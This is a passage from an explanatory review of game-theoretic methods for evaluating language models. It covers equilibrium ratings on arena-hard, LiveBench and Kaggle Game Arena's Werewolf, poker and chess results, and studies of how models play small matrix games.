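Liu and colleagues then rated 17 real models on arena-hard's 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Gemini compared each pair of models eight times on each prompt, for a total of 544,000 judgements. Each pair's answers appeared four times in each order, in case their position affected Gemini's choice.

On the original prompts, the equilibrium rankings were close to Elo's, with a few models moving up or down by one or two places. The researchers then tried to lower the rating of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was in first place, by adding copies of prompts on which it had done badly. They drew the copies at random, with probabilities that fell steeply as the model's average payoff $\bar u$ on a prompt rose:

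$$\Pr(\text{prompt})\propto e^{-10\,\bar u}$$

A prompt with an average payoff of −0.5 was therefore about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn as one with 0.5. After 250 added prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in both equilibrium rankings even after 500. The equilibrium rankings also changed when the researchers replaced affinity entropy with ordinary entropy.

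This confirms that the method works as designed at a realistic scale, but the test only added exact copies of prompts, an attack the theory already covers. An attacker could also write new prompts. One new prompt among 500 counts for about 0.2% of the score in a plain average, but it could count for far more in an equilibrium because, as Liu and colleagues found, the model ratings depend heavily on a few prompts that separate the strongest models.

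The researchers found 80 equilibria of this game in which no player randomises, so each depends on a single prompt. They come from five pairings of a king model and a prompt, and each pairing forms an equilibrium with any of the other 16 models as the rebel. This is probably because the king's answer to that prompt beats all the others by the full margin, so no player can do better by changing its choice. In one pairing, Gemini 1.5 Flash is the king and the prompt asks for a small Python function that collects links, so that equilibrium would give the model the top rating for one good answer.

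The selection method avoids these cases by choosing an equilibrium that mixes several prompts. Liu and colleagues compared this equilibrium with 127 other mixed equilibria and found it the least risky, because the players' total payoff fell the least when they followed different equilibria by mistake.

A more serious problem is that Gemini 1.5 Pro judged its own answers and came first. Liu and colleagues warn that language models may rate their own writing more highly and that nobody should treat the results as an objective ranking. Choosing a different equilibrium would not remove any such bias, because the judge's ratings are already in the payoff table. A second judge from another company would have been a useful check.

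An evaluator can also use the equilibrium to divide a model's rating into contributions from each rival. The three models that tied under the CCE, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, each gained most from comparisons with models in their own families and lost from comparisons with Llama and Mistral models. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may choose which models to release by comparing them with their own earlier or smaller ones. In the analysis of human votes described earlier, Bakshi and colleagues similarly found unusually lopsided results between related models. All the models in this experiment are now several generations old, so their rankings are only of historical interest.

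### LiveBench and the limits of score differences

Liu and colleagues estimate that their solver can handle tens of thousands of prompts and tens of models on ordinary hardware, but a full table of pairwise judgements is expensive to collect, and its size grows with the square of the number of models. Chatbot Arena's votes can't fill the table, because each prompt there has answers from only two models.

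Marris and colleagues avoided this cost by using scores that already existed. They took the August 2024 results for LiveBench's 18 tasks and used the difference between two models' scores as the payoff. Plain averages and Elo gave almost identical ratings. The four models that tied for first under deviation ratings had different strengths:

| Model | Where it was strong |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Writing code |
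| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Summarising |
| GPT-4o | Connections, a word-grouping puzzle |
| Llama 3.1 405B | "Other" |

The last entry appears to pool the tasks other than the four that most influenced the ratings. Three of the leaders therefore stood out on a particular task, while Llama's advantage came from the pooled tasks.

Using score differences saves money but restricts what the game can express. On any single task, the differences around a triangle of models cancel:

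$$\big(S(A,t)-S(B,t)\big)+\big(S(B,t)-S(C,t)\big)+\big(S(C,t)-S(A,t)\big)=0$$

Therefore, no task can contain a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. A fixed mix of tasks can't either, because averaging keeps the sum at zero. The game's strategic content comes entirely from the choice of task. The arena-hard table can contain such cycles, because a judge who compares answers directly can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on the same prompt.

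For deviation ratings, the consequence is even stronger. If we put the score differences into the formula for the deviation gain, the rival's score appears twice with opposite signs and drops out. The rating of model $m'$ becomes

$$r(m')=\sum_t \sigma(t)\,S(m',t)-C$$

where $\sigma(t)$ is the total probability of task $t$ at the equilibrium and $C$ is the same for every model. The LiveBench ratings are thus weighted averages of the 18 scores, shifted by a constant. The plain average gives every task a weight of 1/18, and the game replaces these weights with others. The four leaders tie because the new weights make their averages equal.

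This makes the ratings easier to check than the procedure behind them might suggest. A buyer can check whether the 18 weights suit the intended work and, if they don't, choose others and calculate a new average without solving a game.

An evaluator can bring cycles back by counting wins instead of points. For example, three models might finish in the order A, B, C on one task, B, C, A on a second and C, A, B on a third. If the tasks count equally, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two tasks to one. But a narrow win then counts as much as a wide one, unless the evaluator allows for the uncertainty in each result.

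### The polarix library

Google DeepMind's *polarix* is a software library for building and solving such games. Users can supply the payoffs directly or a table of scores, which *polarix* turns into a three-player game. The library is at an early stage (version 0.1.2) and is not an officially supported Google product.

The quick-start example has five invented agents and three tasks:

| | Task a | Task b | Task c | Average |
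|---|---|---|---|---|
| **skew_a** | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4.33 |
| **skew_b** | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3.33 |
| **skew_c** | 1 | 3 | 7 | 3.67 |
| **weak** | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.33 |
| **strong** | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.67 |

The code uses the "winrate" option for payoffs, solves for the correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy, and draws a chart that breaks down each agent's rating by task. The generalist, "strong", gets 0, the highest possible rating. The three specialists still have substantial probability at the equilibrium because each beats the generalist on one task.

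The example introduces the software well but only weakly supports the method, because a plain average also ranks the generalist first. The code sets a standard deviation of 0.1 for every score but doesn't pass it to the function that builds the game, so anyone adapting the code to noisy scores would need to add that step.

The equilibrium in the example doesn't protect against copies, as the driving game showed earlier, so a user who expects duplicate tasks should remove them first or choose a different solution.

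*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied the library to newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for a leaderboard based on Werewolf, a party game with hidden roles. In the rating game, the third player picks a Werewolf role, and the basic payoff is the difference between two models' win rates in that role. Each win rate is an average over all the teammates and opponents a model happened to have, so the limit on score differences applies here too, and the table does not show which models do well against which others.

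The rating method uses a correlated equilibrium because a Nash equilibrium might put all the weight on one role, where chance results could then decide the ranking. Maximizing entropy spreads the weight over more roles and models.

To adjust for noise, they also replace the difference in win rates with the probability that one model is better than the other. They represent each win rate $v$ by a normal distribution with mean $v$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{v(1-v)}$, and calculate how often a draw from one model's distribution exceeds a draw from the other's. For win rates of 60% and 50%, the probability that the first model is better is 0.56.

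This pulls close comparisons towards 1/2, as Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues intend, but their formula does not depend on the number of games. It uses the standard deviation of single results, whereas the uncertainty in a win rate shrinks as games accumulate. After 1,000 games each, a 10-point lead is very unlikely to be luck, and the usual standard error would give a probability close to 1. The published formula still gives 0.56, so a role with thousands of games gets no more credit for reliability than one with a few dozen.

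## What do equilibrium scores show about models in competitive games?

Kaggle Game Arena is a public platform where language models play games against one another. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's data-science site, launched it with chess in 2025 and added poker and Werewolf in February 2026. The announcement, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026), shows a Werewolf leaderboard with a column headed "Equilibrium Rating", so equilibrium scores are now in public use.

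Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report results for eleven models available in early 2026, though not every model played every game. The score is Elo for chess, chips won for poker and an equilibrium rating for Werewolf.

### Werewolf as a meta-game

Werewolf has eight players: two werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and four ordinary villagers. At the start, only the werewolves know who is on which side. Each night the Doctor protects one player, the Seer learns one player's role, and the werewolves choose a victim. Each day the survivors talk and then vote on whom to exile. The village wins by removing both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up half of the survivors.

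Under the standard rules the village wins too easily, because the Seer can reveal its role at once and the Doctor can protect it every night. When the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro Preview play as all eight players in 500 games under these rules, the village won 73% of them. They then barred the Doctor from protecting itself or the same player two nights in a row, ruled that a tied vote eliminates nobody, and rotated the order of speaking and voting. The village's win rate fell to 57%. They might have chosen different rules had they tested with another model.

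In the meta-game from the previous section, the third player picks one of the four roles. Suppose model P wins 45% of its games as a werewolf and 58% as the Seer, while model Q wins 35% and 54%. If the model players pick P and Q, the role player earns 0.10 by picking the werewolf role and 0.04 by picking the Seer, so it prefers the werewolf role. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues apply the noise adjustment described earlier, find the correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy, and compute each model's payoff rating.

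### The same order by every method

Eight models played 31,472 games of Werewolf. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals:

| | Equilibrium rating (%) | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10 (−0.01 to 0.21) | 151 (144 to 160) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36 (−0.67 to −0.05) | 124 (116 to 132) |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12 (−1.72 to −0.52) | 122 (115 to 130) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31 (−1.98 to −0.64) | 110 (103 to 119) |
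| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67 (−4.33 to −3.01) | 96 (89 to 105) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23 (−6.05 to −4.41) | 50 (43 to 59) |
| Grok 4 | −5.28 (−6.17 to −4.39) | 39 (33 to 48) |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78 (−7.93 to −5.63) | 0 |

Elo, the equilibrium rating, and two voting methods, Copeland and Ranked Pairs, all put the models in the same order. Copeland counts how many rivals each model beats head to head. Ranked Pairs accepts the head-to-head results from the widest margin to the narrowest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. The full data contained no cycles, although small samples of the games did. Without cycles or ties, the two voting methods must agree, so their agreement is not separate evidence for the ranking.

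The equilibrium therefore added nothing for anyone who only wants to know which model is best at Werewolf. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues justify using it partly by arguing that raw win rates mix skill with luck in role assignment. That luck is a real problem in a short tournament, but its effect is tiny over this many games. If the eight models shared the seats evenly, each filled about 31,000, and luck in how often a model was a werewolf would typically shift its overall win rate by about 0.03 percentage points.

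The equilibrium method breaks down each model's rating by role. A role's contribution is its equilibrium probability multiplied by the model's average payoff in that role. For example, if the Seer role has a probability of 0.25 and a model wins 8 percentage points less often as Seer than the rivals it is paired with, the role contributes −2 percentage points to its rating. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning had negative contributions as Seer, and GPT-5 mini did badly in every role.

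The researchers suggest that the two weak Seers had trouble sharing what they knew without drawing suspicion. This is plausible, but the number only shows that their teams lost more often. The researchers also say that both Gemini models contribute positively across the roles. But if the contributions add up to a model's rating, Gemini 3 Flash must have at least one negative contribution, because its rating is below 0. A plain table of win rates by role would reveal the same weaknesses, and the equilibrium only determines how much each one counts.

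Another claimed benefit of equilibrium ratings is tighter confidence intervals. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compared them with a team version of Elo and with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, and found that neither alternative separated the top models as clearly. The table above, which uses an Elo fitted to head-to-head results, shows a more mixed result. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash are almost level on Elo and further apart on the equilibrium rating, but the reverse is true of the two Grok models.

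The equilibrium intervals are also narrow only near the top of the ranking. The leader's interval covers about 3% of the distance between the best and worst ratings, while GPT-5 mini's covers about 33%. Elo intervals cover about 11% for every model except the last, whose rating is fixed at 0. The leader's interval is probably narrow partly because of the method. Under Nash averaging, a model that beats all the others scores exactly 0, however few games it has played. The highest-entropy equilibrium spreads the weight more widely, but it still tends to keep a strong leader's score close to 0.

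### What the role table leaves out

As the previous section noted, each win rate in the role table is an average over all the teammates and opponents a model met, so the table can completely hide a cycle. Suppose that A's werewolves win 70% of their games against villages made up of B and 30% against villages made up of C. B's werewolves win 70% against C and 30% against A, and C's win 70% against A and 30% against B. Each model wins 50% overall as a werewolf, so every payoff for that role is 0.

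If we add a copy of B and the werewolves meet every other model's village equally often, A has two opponents it usually beats, so its average rises to 57%, while C's falls to 43%. The copy changes the payoffs before anyone solves the game. Even deviation ratings, which are clone invariant, could not correct this, because their guarantee covers only copies that leave the existing payoffs unchanged.

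A second weakness is that copies can change the highest-entropy equilibrium, as they did in the driving game. For example, listing the villager role four times, once for each villager in the game, could give it more total weight than listing it once. Liu and colleagues used affinity entropy to prevent this. Game Arena follows their design but uses ordinary entropy.

Neither weakness seems to have distorted the Werewolf ranking, since the head-to-head results gave the same order. But if a later pool of models had real cycles, the equilibrium ranking could be misleading, and the role table would not show this.

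### What chip totals hide in poker

Unlike the Werewolf table, the poker results include a separate record for every pair of models. Ten models played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, with 20,000 hands for each pair and 900,000 in total. Each match lasted 100 hands, and the models could see the full history of the match. To reduce the effect of luck, they played each sequence of deals twice, swapping cards and seats the second time.

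The score is the average number of big blinds won per 100 hands, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand:

| Rank | Model | Big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.2 | 46.6 |
| 2 | o3 | 29.7 |
| 3 | Grok 4 | 27.1 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6 |
| 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.8 |
| 6 | Gemini 3 Flash | 5.5 |
| 7 | DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 |
| 8 | Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 |
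| 9 | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19.2 |
| 10 | GPT-5 mini | −94.9 |

Grok 4 came third, although it won more than half of its matches against only three of its nine opponents. A player can lose most of its matches and still finish ahead if its wins are much larger than its losses. For example, a player that loses 10 big blinds in each of six matches and wins 40 in each of four finishes 100 ahead. Grok 4's aggressive play fits this pattern. When an opponent opened with a raise, it reraised 57% of the time, compared with 35% for the next most aggressive model. It also won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the highest win rate in any pairing.

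Poker is zero-sum, so GPT-5 mini's losses were other models' gains, and they equal about two-thirds of the combined winnings of the six profitable models. The chip totals therefore depend heavily on how well each model exploited one weak opponent. Although GPT-5 mini finished last, it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash.

Game Arena did not compute an equilibrium for poker, but its win rates give part of the answer. GPT-5.2 won between 57% and 76% of its matches against each opponent. If the payoff is the log-odds of winning a match, Nash averaging would give GPT-5.2 all the weight and rank the other models only by their results against it, ignoring, for example, Grok 4's wins over GPT-5 mini. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 would tie, since each won 42% of its matches against GPT-5.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would come just behind with 40%.

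Which score is more useful depends on the opponents a model will face. If many of them will be weak, the chips a model wins matter more, and Grok 4 is good at winning chips from weak opponents. If the model will play against the best of this group, its results against GPT-5.2 matter more. Neither score shows how much a specialist poker program could win from these models, because no such program is in the table.

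### Different games, different leaders

Eight models played all three games. Their order changes a good deal from game to game:

| Rank among the eight | Chess | Poker | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
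| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 5 |

A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For the eight models here, it is 0.62 between chess and Werewolf, 0.21 between Werewolf and poker, and 0.02 between chess and poker. Eight models are too few for precise estimates, but the large changes in rank between games are not just noise. Gemini 3 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.5 by more than 1,000 Elo points in chess but finishes well behind it in poker, where Gemini folded too many hands.

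If each game counted as one vote, Gemini 3 Pro would beat every other model by at least two games to one. Reporting only that result would hide that the model lost money at poker.

These models are now old. In November 2026 Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, published Game Arena results for 39 models on ten games, including chess and poker but not Werewolf. The new leaderboard doesn't use an equilibrium. It fits one Elo-type rating per model to all the results, weighted so that every game counts equally:

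| | Overall rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 |

Gemini 4 Carbon came first in six of the nine games it played, second in two, and last of 39 models in the remaining one. A hostile task chooser would choose that last game, but the result has little effect on the overall rating. Gemini 4 Carbon has no poker results, and poker is still a weak point for some Gemini models. Gemini 3.5 Flash was sixth of 39 in chess and last of 28 in poker, although Gemini 3.7 Flash ranked in the top five in both.

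Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that their rating assumes each model has a single strength and that strength is transitive. It also gives each game the same weight, even if some are redundant. Five of the ten games are board games in which both players can see everything, so they make up half of the score. The researchers tried six other ways of combining the results and found similar rankings, and at least four of the top five models stayed in the top five each time. The leaders are evidently strong on most of the games, but their order depends on which games the organisers include.

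They also publish a profile of each model on six skills, such as planning and social reasoning. Experts rated how much each game requires each skill, and the profile weights a model's results by these ratings. Gemini 4 Carbon is at or near the top on all six, so the profile doesn't show its last place either.

*Poker Arena* (2026) replaces the single score with nine measures of how seven models play poker, and four of the models lead on at least one measure. Its tournaments cover only 1,000 hands. Game Arena used 180,000 hands per model and still had a margin of error of about 7 big blinds either way for GPT-5.2, so some of the measured differences between the seven models in *Poker Arena* could be luck.

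### When opponents' mistakes decide the ranking

A payoff table also treats every win alike, even when the opponent lost by making an invalid move. *MINDGAMES* (2026) examines this problem in a contest at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, where 76 teams entered 944 agents in four games. The contest rated them with TrueSkill, a relative of Elo that also tracks the uncertainty in each rating. Invalid moves were common in the final stage, and each game treated them differently:

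| | Games with an error | Usual result of an invalid move |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, repeated, three players | 0% | Counts as cooperating |
| Colonel Blotto, dividing troops between battlefields | 8.5% | One retry, then a loss |
| Codenames, giving teammates one-word clues | 38.6% | Immediate loss |
| Secret Mafia, a six-player relative of Werewolf | 50.3% | Often corrected, sometimes fatal |

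The problem was worst in Secret Mafia. The top three agents in the division for small models played 368 games in total. They made errors in 14 of them, while at least one opponent made an error in 365. An opponent's fatal error ended 170 of the games, after fewer than three turns on average. A full game takes eight to twelve turns, so these games left little time for deception or deduction. The agents may be good at Secret Mafia, but their rankings mostly reflect that they avoided errors their opponents made.

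The organisers propose treating the leaderboard as a measure of surviving other agents' failures if more than about 30% of games contain an error and the typical failure comes before the halfway point. This is a useful warning, but a game can pass the check because its errors go unrecorded. The prisoner's dilemma has a perfect record partly because the software replaces an invalid answer with "cooperate". An opponent can then easily exploit an agent that produces nonsense by defecting, and the log shows no failure.

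An equilibrium score can reduce the effect of an opponent's crashes on the ranking when the table records each pair of models separately. Suppose A beats B in 45% of their games, and both also play C, which tends to crash in long games. A plays slowly, so its games run long and it beats C 99% of the time, while B beats C 85% of the time. A has the better average, 72% against 70%. But B beats both of its rivals, so Nash averaging gives B all the weight and ranks it first, however often C crashes against A.

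This remedy doesn't work for Game Arena's Werewolf ratings, because the role table mixes results against reliable and unreliable opponents. In Werewolf, Game Arena instead limits the damage by skipping the turn of a model that repeatedly gives an unreadable answer and continuing the game.

*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* separately estimates how reliably an agent avoids timeouts and invalid moves and how well it does in games that reach a proper end. It uses about 38,000 matches across 30 games, involving 57 models as well as human players. With separate estimates, a buyer could see whether an agent needs better software around it or better play.

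The two qualities are hard to separate completely, as Game Arena's chess results show. Models in its games get no list of legal moves and lose after four invalid attempts in a row. Weak models such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 often needed more than ten retries in a game, mostly in the later stages, when positions are more complicated. If models tend to fail in hard positions, the games they finish will tend to be the easier ones, and a score based only on those games will overstate their ability.

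## What is learned by having models play small matrix games directly?

In a small matrix game, the evaluator can calculate every equilibrium and best response in advance and compare the model's choices with them.

*GTBench* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the set of ten games mentioned at the start, was an early benchmark of this kind. It found that the language models of the time could barely win a match against a search program in tic-tac-toe, Connect-4, Breakthrough or Nim. Those results are now out of date, but theாbenchmark also found that lower regret did not mean better reasoning in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is still instructive. GPT-4 had more regret than the weaker CodeLlama-34b because it stayed silent (cooperated) more often, and staying silent gives a player a lower payoff than defecting, whatever its partner does.

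### Distance, loss and noise

The simplest measure is how far the players' observed frequencies are from the nearest equilibrium. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this "Nash distance" but warns that play can match an equilibrium's frequencies and still be exploitable. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, each shows heads half the time. Two players who alternate heads and tails have a distance of 0, yet anyone who notices the pattern can beat either one every round.

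Distance also ignores how much a mistake costs. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, measure the cost in zero-sum games. They ask a model for both players' mixed strategies, $p$ for the row player and $q$ for the column player, and add up what each player could gain by switching to a best response. If $A$ holds the row player's payoffs, the total is

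$$\text{Exploit}(A,p,q)=\max_i\,(Aq)_i-\min_j\,(p^{\top}A)_j$$

They divide this by twice the range of payoffs and count anything below 0.10 as a success. For example, suppose a model's solution to matching pennies, with payoffs of 1 and −1, has the column player show heads half the time. If the row player shows heads 65% of the time, the solution scores 0.075 and counts as a success, but at 80% it scores 0.15 and does not.

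Quantal response treats mistakes as noise that becomes rarer as they become more costly. It uses the earlier logit formula, with $\lambda=1/\tau$:

$$\Pr(a)=\frac{e^{\lambda U(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\lambda U(a')}}$$

Here $U(a)$ is the expected payoff of move $a$. The evaluator finds the $\lambda$ that best fits the model's choices. This $\lambda$ is 0 if the model picks at random and rises as the model picks the best response more reliably.

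The value of $\lambda$ depends partly on the payoff units and the sampling temperature, although many authors call it a rationality parameter. In the mixed-interest table from the first section, move a always earns the row player 3 more than b. If a model picks move a 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1, so $e^{3\lambda}=9$ and $\lambda=0.73$. If we multiply every payoff by ten and the model behaves as before, $\lambda$ falls to 0.073. For a one-word answer, halving the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, doubles $\lambda$.

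*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) corrects a March 2026 study by the same researchers and shows how much can go wrong in estimating $\lambda$. In the main game, each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6, claims to have at least that number, and decides which claims to challenge. The March study compared the models with an equilibrium in which players with low numbers bluff 34% of the time, but the game the models actually played has an equilibrium in which those players bluff two-thirds of the time.

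GPT-4o-mini bluffed least of the models with usable data (11% of the time with low numbers) but had the highest $\lambda$, 1.11. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, 0.53. These estimates still use the payoffs assumed in the first version, so they show how closely the choices follow a formula that doesn't describe the game. Assuming simply that each model bluffs at its own fixed rate predicted new choices at least as well. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore no longer treat $\lambda$ as a measure of rationality.

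### How many steps ahead?

*LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how deeply models reason about an opponent. It tested 22 models on 13 small games, with 30 trials of each. Its method combines quantal response with levels of reasoning. A level-0 player picks at random, a level-1 player responds to level 0, a level-2 player responds to a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on, with less noise at higher levels. The method treats a model's choices as a mixture of these levels, in which level $k$ has the share $d^k e^{-d}/k!$, and estimates the average depth $d$.

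Some of the estimates for the basic version of each game were:

| | Competitive | Cooperation | Mixed motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 |
| GPT-o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 |
| Granite 3.1 MoE (3 billion parameters) | 1.10 | 3.40 | 3.90 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that the first three models reason most deeply overall, each in different kinds of games. But the tiny Granite model scores highest in the mixed-motive game, which is a reason to doubt the measure.

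The printed mixed-motive example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every player at level 1 or above defects. Only level-0 players, whose share is $e^{-d}$, choose at random. The method therefore predicts that a model of depth $d$ will defect at most $1-\tfrac12 e^{-d}$ of the time, which is 57% for GPT-o1 and 99% for Granite. In this game the score measures how often a model defects, and a model that always cooperated would get the same depth as one that chose at random.

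The researchers also read the models' reasoning. GPT-o1 usually looked for the move with the best worst case, GPT-o3-mini tried to predict its opponent, and DeepSeek-R1 assumed that the opponent would pursue its own payoff. The researchers suggest that GPT-o1's caution hurt it outside competitive games. Caution can't explain its low score in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting also has the better worst case there, a payoff of 1 rather than 0.

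Games that need different numbers of reasoning steps would test depth more directly. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts two-action games this way. In two of its families, each with 36 games, only one player has a dominant move, meaning one that is best whatever the other player does. Reaching the equilibrium takes one step in one family and two in the other.

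### When equilibrium play is the wrong target

An equilibrium strategy can be a poor choice against a predictable opponent. The equilibrium mixture earns 0 on average against the player from the first section who chose rock half the time, while always playing paper earns 1/4. A model that always plays paper against this player is therefore far from equilibrium, but it is playing the best response.

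Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, found this kind of behaviour in a game based on an old Chinese story about horse racing. Each player has seven horses of different speeds. In every round, both pick a horse they have not yet used, and the faster horse wins a point. Picking at random is an equilibrium strategy. Since language models are poor at producing random numbers, Yang's software suggested a random horse, which the model could use or ignore. Five models played ten tournaments against each opponent under each of three prompts. One prompt told the story and encouraged clever play, another gave only the rules, and the third stated that random play was the equilibrium.

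The weaker models mostly ignored the suggestions under every prompt. Doubao 1.5 Pro, for example, kept racing its fastest horse early. The stronger models followed the suggestions more when the prompt revealed the equilibrium and they played each other. Against weaker models, they stopped following the suggestions and exploited their opponents' predictable play, much as some models in the earlier poker tournament profited from one weak opponent.

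Ignoring the suggestions is not necessarily a mistake, because every order of horses has the same expected score against an opponent who picks at random. A fixed order loses nothing until an opponent exploits it. The prompt that reveals the answer also tests whether a model follows advice more than whether it can work out when to randomise.

One solution is to use programmed opponents, so that the evaluator knows the best response. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), models played 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an algorithm set to reason a fixed number of steps ahead. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) also uses a fixed opponent in repeated matrix games, and the model has to infer the opponent's strategy from its past moves.

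A game with several equilibria has no single correct answer either. In the driving game, keeping left is right only if the other driver does the same. Jia and colleagues' cooperation game also has two equilibria, like the earlier choice between ambitious and cautious agents:

| | Risky | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Risky** | 8, 8 | 0, 7 |
| **Safe** | 7, 0 | 5, 5 |

Against a random opponent, the safe move earns 6 on average and the risky move earns 4, so every level above 0 plays safe. This "cooperation" game therefore gives high scores to cautious models and a depth of 0 to a model that always makes the risky move, hoping to earn 8, even though two such models would earn more than two that play safe.

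Models can also earn more than their equilibrium payoffs. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues told thirteen models that the other players were running the same model, and gave them no way to communicate. In two-player games, two of the thirteen, both frontier models, consistently earned more than the Nash equilibrium payoff, as two copies do when they both cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Results were much worse in team games with four or more agents.

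### Recall or calculation?

The prisoner's dilemma and its solution appear in many textbooks, so a model may have memorized the answer rather than worked it out. Developers also deliberately train models on such games. *GIFT* (2026) trains models on the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and other classic games, varying the wording and payoffs so that the models don't just learn particular numbers.

*CHBench* (2025) uses four classic games and eleven random ones. A model only has to recognise a prisoner's dilemma to give the one-shot equilibrium answer, since that answer is "defect" in every version of the game. The paper's argument that the classics can't leak from training, because each is a class of games rather than a specific payoff table, is therefore unconvincing.

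Nie and colleagues instead generated new zero-sum tables with random whole-number payoffs. Their model, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B, had perfect accuracy on textbook games but did badly on these. The table shows how often different methods came close enough to equilibrium to count as a success. The two rows for the model take the best of four attempts:

| | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|
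| Model before training | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| Equal weight on every move | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| The single move with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% |
| Model after training on solved 2×2 and 3×3 games | 100% | 97% | 61% |

Showing the untrained model three solved examples lowered its success on 2×2 games from 34% to 10%. Once the model was trained, reordering the rows and columns or adding a constant to every payoff hardly affected the quality of its answers, which suggests that it was calculating them.

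The results contrast sharply with those on textbook games, but the tasks probably differed in more than familiarity. The textbook task relied on matching a named game to an action, while the new task required exact probabilities for both players in a strict data format. The format alone can cause failure, and Qwen3-32B, a larger model, gave a valid answer only 8% of the time. The results are good evidence about this small model under these conditions, but they don't show that a frontier model with room to reason would fail.

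Another remedy is to disguise a familiar game. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) rewrote the rules of tic-tac-toe and Nim without changing their structure. Models often recognized the original game under the milder disguises and rarely under the stronger ones, but they played about equally well in all versions. Faulty memory was therefore probably not the main cause of their mistakes in these games. Changing a matrix game's payoffs tests reasoning better than renaming it does, because new payoffs can change the correct answer.

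### The same payoffs in different words

Wording can change a model's play even when the payoffs stay the same. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described their bluffing game in three ways and had two models play against themselves. The table shows how often they bluffed with low numbers:

| | Original story | Formal description | Payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 67% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 59% | 58% |

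An evaluator who used only the original story would conclude that GPT-4o-mini rarely bluffs. The cause of the difference is unclear because, besides changing the story, the other two prompts avoided the word "bluff" and displayed the permitted range of claims each round. Each cell had only ten games, but a rise from 8% to 65% is too large to be noise.

A persona in the prompt can have a similar effect. Jia and colleagues found that telling a model it was a woman raised the estimated depth of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, among others. The labels of the moves can also matter, so *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* replaced "rock", "paper" and "scissors" with other labels.

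FAIRGAME is a framework for running the same game with different models, languages and personalities. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) used it to run a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in English and Vietnamese, with all payoffs multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10, which leaves every best response unchanged. Mistral Large defected more as the payoffs grew, as quantal response with a fixed $\lambda$ would predict. GPT-4o defected less, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear pattern. Models that cooperated more in one language often cooperated less in the other.

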